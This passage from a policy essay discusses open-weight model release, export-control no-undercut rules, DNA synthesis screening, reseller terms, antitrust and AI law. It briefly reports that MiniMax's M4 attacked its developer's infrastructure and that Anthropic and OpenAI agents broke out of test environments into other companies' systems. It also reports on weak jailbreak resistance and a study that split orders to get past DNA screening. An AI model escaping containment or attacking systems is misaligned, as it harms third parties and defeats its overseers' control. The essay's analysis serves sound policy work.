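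### The marginal-risk test and its moving baseline

Whether a release is dangerous depends partly on what people can already get. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that anyone assessing open-weight models should look at *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

An assessor names a specific threat, estimates how large it already is and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence of what the new model adds. Finally, the assessor asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against and states the assumptions. By this test, a model that recites a textbook adds almost nothing, because the textbook is already available, but one that can tell a beginner why an experiment failed may add a lot.

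The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used this test in a July 2024 report that President Biden had ordered. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting the open-weight models available at the time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew.

Each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds less than 5 units of harm a year, and each new model adds 4. Every release passes, and after ten of them the annual harm has risen by 40 units. The regulator would have rejected a single model that added all 40. This is the mistake in Glover's bandit example, where each bandit counts a tiny contribution as zero.

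Measuring every model against a fixed date, such as January 2026, would capture the growing total harm. But the tenth developer would then be blamed for harm that its own refusal couldn't prevent, since the first nine models would still be available. The total seems to be the right measure for a government that can bind many developers, while a developer deciding alone should consider what its own release adds, including how much sooner it makes an ability available than the next release would.

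Assessors also have to decide whether to include closed models in the baseline. If the developer of a closed model gives a capability only to users it has vetted, an open-weight model with the same test score makes that capability available to everyone else. A baseline that treats the two models as equivalent would greatly understate what the open-weight release adds.

### Safeguards that might survive release

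Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous someone could make them by training them further. Wallace and colleagues at the company trained one version of the larger model on biology tasks with access to the web and another on hacking challenges, aiming to make each as capable as possible. Both did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in each field. The biology version might have been slightly more capable than existing open-weight models, but not substantially so. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights.

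This is a much better test than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions and counting refusals, because it assumes that somebody will remove the refusals. OpenAI also had outside experts review the method. But the test covers only what OpenAI's staff could achieve with 2025 techniques, and the weights will be available to people with better techniques. Comparing gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models also brings back the problem of the moving baseline.

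*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested whether a model would be safer if it never learned dangerous material. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

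A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool, so filtering makes the user do more of the work. The tests also used small models and questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Hacking knowledge looks harder to filter out, because a model has to understand how code goes wrong to write good code.

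Developers of the strongest open-weight models don't seem to have moved far in this direction. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026 and found that their safeguards put up little resistance. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model helped with exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it may have resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai did the opposite of filtering with GLM-5.3. It trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

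### Developers that held weights back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by today's standards, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Two graduate students published their own copy of it that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. OpenAI's refusal therefore kept this capability from the public for about six months, roughly the same as Epoch's estimate for hacking ability today.

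Z.ai's delay was much shorter. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while letting selected security partners use the model. Maintainers were patching the flaws Claude had found at a rate of about three a day, which would fix some 45 in two weeks. Z.ai was also strengthening its own safeguards, so it may have gained more from the delay than defenders did.

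Other Chinese developers have gone further since. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and will supply them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax said that in its own tests M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. DeepSeek has published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting these companies as responsible. If MiniMax restricted M4 only by training it to refuse, users who get the weights could probably undo the restriction.

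### What governments do about open weights

American policy is stricter for models that a developer can withdraw than for models it can't. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the voluntary framework for these tests, which the White House showed companies in August, covers closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities but exempts American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open-weight models may face review later if they make a breakthrough. The exemption is defensible while the best American open-weight model trails by six months. But the government had still not published the framework in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026),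 so outsiders can't check what would count as a breakthrough.

Washington hasn't banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that it was relying on procurement bans and support for American alternatives, and hadn't put the developers on the Entity List over distillation. Listing them would make it harder for them to buy American technology for their next models, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. Weights are no longer a chokepoint once they are online, so controls would have to target inputs such as chips.

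The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, about as many as 10,000 H100s perform in a month. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, whether or not it publishes the weights. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order would affect the developer and the companies that host the model, but not private copies.

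China's choice matters most for the lag between closed and open models, because its developers publish the strongest open weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance the two. Officials had just talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A developer can't keep a public download inside one country, so strict limits would probably end open releases of those models. On Raschka's figures, the best remaining source of open weights would be about six months behind the closed developers instead of three. People would still have the copies of Kimi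 K3.1 Pro they had downloaded, so the extra three months would apply only to abilities that no Chinese developer had yet released.

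## Rules that make one refusal bind others

If China stopped open releases of its best models, the decision would bind all Chinese developers but none abroad. Governments that control exports of chemical and nuclear equipment have faced this problem for decades, because a buyer refused in one country can apply to a company in another. Their main answer is the no-undercut rule.

### Denial notices and consultation

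The Australia Group is an informal group of states that coordinate their export controls on goods useful for making chemical and biological weapons. According to Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, its control lists serve as de facto international standards. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) include a no-undercut rule, which works like this:

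1. A member refuses a licence to export an item on the group's lists.
2. It notifies the other members. The membership criteria, which the WTO has summarised, include a system for sending such notices in confidence.
3. Another member receives an application for an "essentially identical" export. This means the same germ or chemical or, for equipment, similar specifications and performance and the same recipient.
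4. That member must consult the one that refused before it grants a licence.
5. It then makes its own decision, and may still approve the sale.
6. The duty to consult ends when the original denial expires or the government that issued it withdraws it.

The rule therefore allows undercutting but makes sure that a government hears why another one refused, which is the pooling of knowledge that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Suppose three governments would each independently refuse a sale with probability 0.9, so that all three refuse 73% of the time. If hearing about the first refusal raises the other two governments' probability of refusing to 0.97, all three refuse 85% of the time. The rule takes effect only after a government has refused, so a buyer who applies first to the most lenient government may never trigger it.

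A buyer can also come back under another company's name, and officials then have to recognise the new recipient as a front. The guidelines partly cover this by having members consider the role of brokers and whether anyone has previously denied the end user a transfer.

A more serious gap, at least for new technology, is that the rule leaves out "catch-all" denials, in which a government blocks goods that aren't on any list because it suspects they are meant for weapons. The group encourages members to share information about these denials but doesn't require consultation. A dangerous AI capability would probably appear before anybody had listed it, so other governments could ignore the earliest refusals.

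The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a similar procedure since 1992 for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Members tell each other about denials and agree not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the member that denied it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists cover intrusion software, requires much less. Its founding document, the *Initial Elements*, lets members approve sales similar to ones another member has denied. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member that approves a sale essentially identical to one another member denied in the past three years must tell the others within 60 days. The exporter already has its licence by then, so the government that refused can complain but can't stop the sale.

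Israel, where NSO and Paragon are based, isn't a member of Wassenaar, although it uses the group's control lists. Bromley and Maletta also doubt that Wassenaar can lead on new controls in the current international environment. They count 43 states that have promised to use export controls against abuses of surveillance tools. Of the 188 manufacturers they identified, 68% are in those states and about 60 are elsewhere. The EU has a stronger rule for its members, which must consult any member state that denied an essentially identical export and explain themselves to the others if they then approve the sale. It should therefore have been hard for another EU exporter to make the spyware sales listed as denied in the EU's licensing figures, but an Israeli exporter could ignore those denials.

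There is little evidence on whether governments follow these rules, because the notices and consultations are confidential. Outsiders can't count how often a member consulted another and approved the sale anyway. The best public evidence dates from 2002, when the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* that the United States had failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 licences it had denied since 1996. Without those notices, other members couldn't have known to consult the US about the denials.

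### How DNA companies screen orders

Companies that make DNA to order face the same problem but have no rule against undercutting. A laboratory sends a sequence over the internet and receives the DNA by post. In 2002, chemists built a working poliovirus from such DNA, and some companies began checking their orders.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes two kinds of check. In *customer screening*, the seller verifies the buyer's identity, checks the name against sanctions lists and looks for warning signs, such as an unusual payment method or a stated purpose that doesn't fit the buyer's job. In *sequence screening*, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms. If the closest match is a regulated germ or toxin, an expert reviews the order and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more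 information about the customer.

Expert review is expensive and makes up a growing share of the cost of an order as DNA gets cheaper. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, fully automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. Critics said it would catch less than many companies' existing methods, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November, five companies, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen every order and have an expert review possible matches. In this case, competitors agreed on a stricter standard when they could have chosen a cheaper one.

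The consortium's protocol covers refusing and reporting an order. But a company that receives the same order the next day has no general way to know that another company refused it. In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders, look for related ones at other vendors and alert the police, but the industry still doesn't have one.

### The test with 38 providers

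In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested what this gap allows. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, and in some cases from the gene for the poison ricin, from 38 providers. They used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and the office address of a nonprofit with no laboratory. Each piece was legal and harmless by itself, and they designed the orders so that a provider following the US guidance of the time could detect them.

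Of the 38 providers, 36 shipped, and only one of them asked for evidence that the work was authorised. That company had noticed the ricin but shipped the influenza pieces without comment. Together the companies supplied enough DNA to cover the 1918 influenza genome several times over, although turning DNA into a live virus takes considerable further skill. Edison and colleagues also think the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because related modern strains have given people some immunity.

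The consortium called the study misleading when the results first came out in 2024. It said that the companies knew the orders were connected with well-known laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened them correctly. That may excuse some of its members, who made up about a third of the companies tested, but it doesn't explain the results at eight American companies outside the consortium. The researchers placed new orders with these eight several weeks after law enforcement was due to have discussed the results with each one. All eight shipped influenza pieces again, this time undisguised, and none asked for authorisation.

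Several consortium members told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences and shipped them anyway, because the pieces were legal and they couldn't see what other companies were supplying. They also said that asking for authorisation would lose them customers to less careful firms. So these companies needed to know about each other's orders and needed their competitors to face the same rules, because better detection software alone wouldn't have solved either problem.

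France offers some evidence that law can supply the second of these. After the French government publicised in 2024 that its rules covered certain pieces of dangerous DNA, more providers serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had turned down free ones. Edison and colleagues call this a natural experiment, but they give no figures, and Esvelt founded the organisation behind one of the free tools. It is still believable that publicising the rules increased screening, because they carry criminal penalties.

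### Sharing refused orders, and the American policy of November 2026

Edison and colleagues want a system to track regulated pieces across companies and borders. It would compare encrypted orders, so companies could detect a split order without showing each other their customers' designs. Commercial screening services could do something similar if they could share partial matches without breaching privacy. Either system would need Chinese providers to join, because by one estimate they have 40% of the world market.

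Providers would need to share refusals even if most of them screened. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. One is for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers. If exactly 80% did, a customer who tried three providers at random would have a 49% chance of finding at least one that didn't. If the first refusal reached the other providers, those attempts would no longer be independent. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep bad actors from working out which companies would let an order through. That goal conflicts somewhat with publishing lists of approved suppliers, since anyone can see which suppliers are missing.

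The United States adopted such a list on 5 November 2026, in its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (summarised in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must also block any job that approved software hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

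In effect, the government is using buyers' refusals to get vendors to refuse too. It tells a very large group of customers not to buy from companies that don't screen, and it punishes customers who disobey, but it doesn't order any company to screen. A researcher who violates the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. This should work well on suppliers that need university business, but a company that sells only to private customers can go on as before.

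The policy also moves some way towards Church's clearinghouse. Screening services must now report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could in principle notice that one customer had tried several companies. But the next supplier the customer tries gets no warning, and may ship the order before an investigator has read the report.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Esvelt welcomed the policy but warned that someone could still split an order among several suppliers. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, and that someone could make a dangerous germ without synthetic DNA. NIST may also lack the money for its new duties. Since this is executive policy, a later president can withdraw it, as Donald Trump did with the previous framework in May 2025.

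Congress could extend the screening duty to every seller. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in the Senate in January, would require all companies selling to American customers to screen their orders and would provide for audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House has its own bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that making screening a condition of access to the American market could spread it abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The EU is considering a legal screening requirement in its proposed Biotech Act, while Britain has guidance.

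Many gene synthesis companies want to be regulated. Large American manufacturers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which draws on interviews with companies in the industry, argues for uniform standards. Established firms already pay for screening, so they have a legitimate reason to want everybody else to pay for it too, though they may also hope that the rules will burden smaller competitors.

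### AI design tools

AI has strengthened the case for mandatory screening in two ways. Chatbots can help with laboratory problems and suggest ways around the checks, so more people might be able to misuse an order. Specialised design tools can propose proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence, and screening software that looks for close matches may miss them.

In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, DNA companies and other organisations showed that such designs could get past some screening tools. They also helped write a software patch, and Epstein and colleagues report that the patched tools flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders. That is a good result for the designs they tested, but someone with a newer design tool may get more orders past the screening.

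NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA company could then see that a design came from a particular tool. A missing mark would prove little, though, since someone with bad intentions would presumably choose a tool that doesn't add one.

AI developers have also come to rely on DNA companies' refusals. Edison and colleagues note that developers of biological design tools explicitly assume that better protections will exist. If those protections have gaps, a developer that relied on them when it released its tool took a larger risk than it thought.

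### Use limits that resellers must pass on

An AI developer that sells through other companies can forbid certain uses in its contracts and require those companies to impose the same terms on their customers. The 2022 licence for BLOOM, an open-weight model from the research collaboration BigScience, requires anyone who passes on the model to include the list of forbidden uses in any agreement that governs it.

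Other trades have comparable rules. Before approving an export, an Australia Group government should satisfy itself that the buyer won't re-export the goods, that the buyer's government would control any re-export, or that nobody will pass the goods on without the exporting government's consent. Members of the gene synthesis consortium don't sell DNA sequences from regulated pathogens to resellers unless the reseller identifies the final users and shows that they comply.

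A term of this kind gets weaker with each company it passes through. If three companies stand between the developer and the user, and each enforces the terms on its customers 80% of the time, the limits hold for only about half of users. The companies also have a reason not to look closely at their customers. If a reseller can earn $100,000 from a forbidden customer and would lose a $1 million contract if the developer found out, refusing pays only when the chance of discovery is above 10%. Without audits, discovery depends on a journalist or a whistleblower, as it did with Microsoft and Unit 8200.

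An audit needs access to something that identifies the final user. Anthropic had no such access on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it had to take the customer's word that its two bans were being followed. Even when a developer can inspect a reseller's accounts, it may find only the name of another company. Test purchases would be a cheaper check. The new American policy has NIST test DNA suppliers instead of accepting their assurances, and an AI developer could likewise pose as a customer that its resellers are supposed to refuse. This would catch careless resellers who could lose their permission to resell, but it wouldn't do much about the proxies that sell Claude in China, since they never had permission.

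### Antitrust law and joint refusals

Companies could avoid this problem by agreeing on whom to refuse or what not to build, but American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. A company acting alone may generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919. But the Sherman Act forbids agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include joint refusals to deal. Courts condemn some joint refusals almost automatically, especially when powerful competitors use them to shut out a rival. For others, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

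Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restrains competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this because a company can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they agreed not to sell a capability because a race to sell it would be unsafe.

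A shared safety standard has a better chance, particularly if it is open to everyone and each company still decides for itself about each customer. The gene synthesis consortium has had a common protocol for refusing orders since 2009. It has advantages that AI developers lack, because its protocol relies heavily on official lists of dangerous germs and the government has published guidance asking companies to do much the same thing.

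On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders had in effect reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, since competitors may speak and even act alike because each has separately reached the same view of the danger. A promise to slow down if the others do is closer to an agreement, so a proposal like Pachocki's for common limits among developers carries more legal risk than Anthropic's six-week delay.

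Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right. Developers can already publish their test results, warn each other about an attack or adopt a rival's safeguards without limiting what they sell. An agreement to withhold a model or postpone a training run would restrict their sales, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to want antitrust protection before signing.

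In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published experts' answers to a question on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify which agreements the government would leave alone, but private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers could still sue. An exemption broad enough to block those suits could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high or exclude new competitors.

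One fairly safe way for companies to act together is to ask for a law. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors to lobby jointly, even for rules that would restrain competition. Developers could therefore campaign together for the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants, although a private agreement to observe the same wait might be illegal.

### Laws that cover every vendor

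The EU has already made some refusals compulsory. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned anyone from selling or using AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. Amazon's rivals could keep selling face recognition to police after Amazon withdrew, but under the EU's ban no one can lawfully supply this kind of system in the EU market. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it couldn't have settled a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

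The Act has no similar list of forbidden abilities for general-purpose models such as Claude, but it lets the European Commission act against individual models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

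The duties apply to every provider of a sufficiently capable model, but a restriction would apply only to the model in question, so the Commission would have to act separately against a rival's similar model. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

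California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose safety information, but neither law forbids releasing a dangerous model or specifies which customers to turn away. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires them to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

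Legislators in both states tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The same senator's SB 53 followed a year later without the ban. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the Act closer to California's. A ban would have required someone to decide how much risk is unreasonable, and legislators, developers and courts had no agreed way to measure that. Disclosure rules avoid the question by letting each developer set its own limits.

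SB 53 gives those limits some legal force, because California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. If a framework rules out releasing a model with certain abilities, the company can't release one without changing the framework or risking a fine. But it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and its competitors don't have to adopt the same limits. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under a law described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
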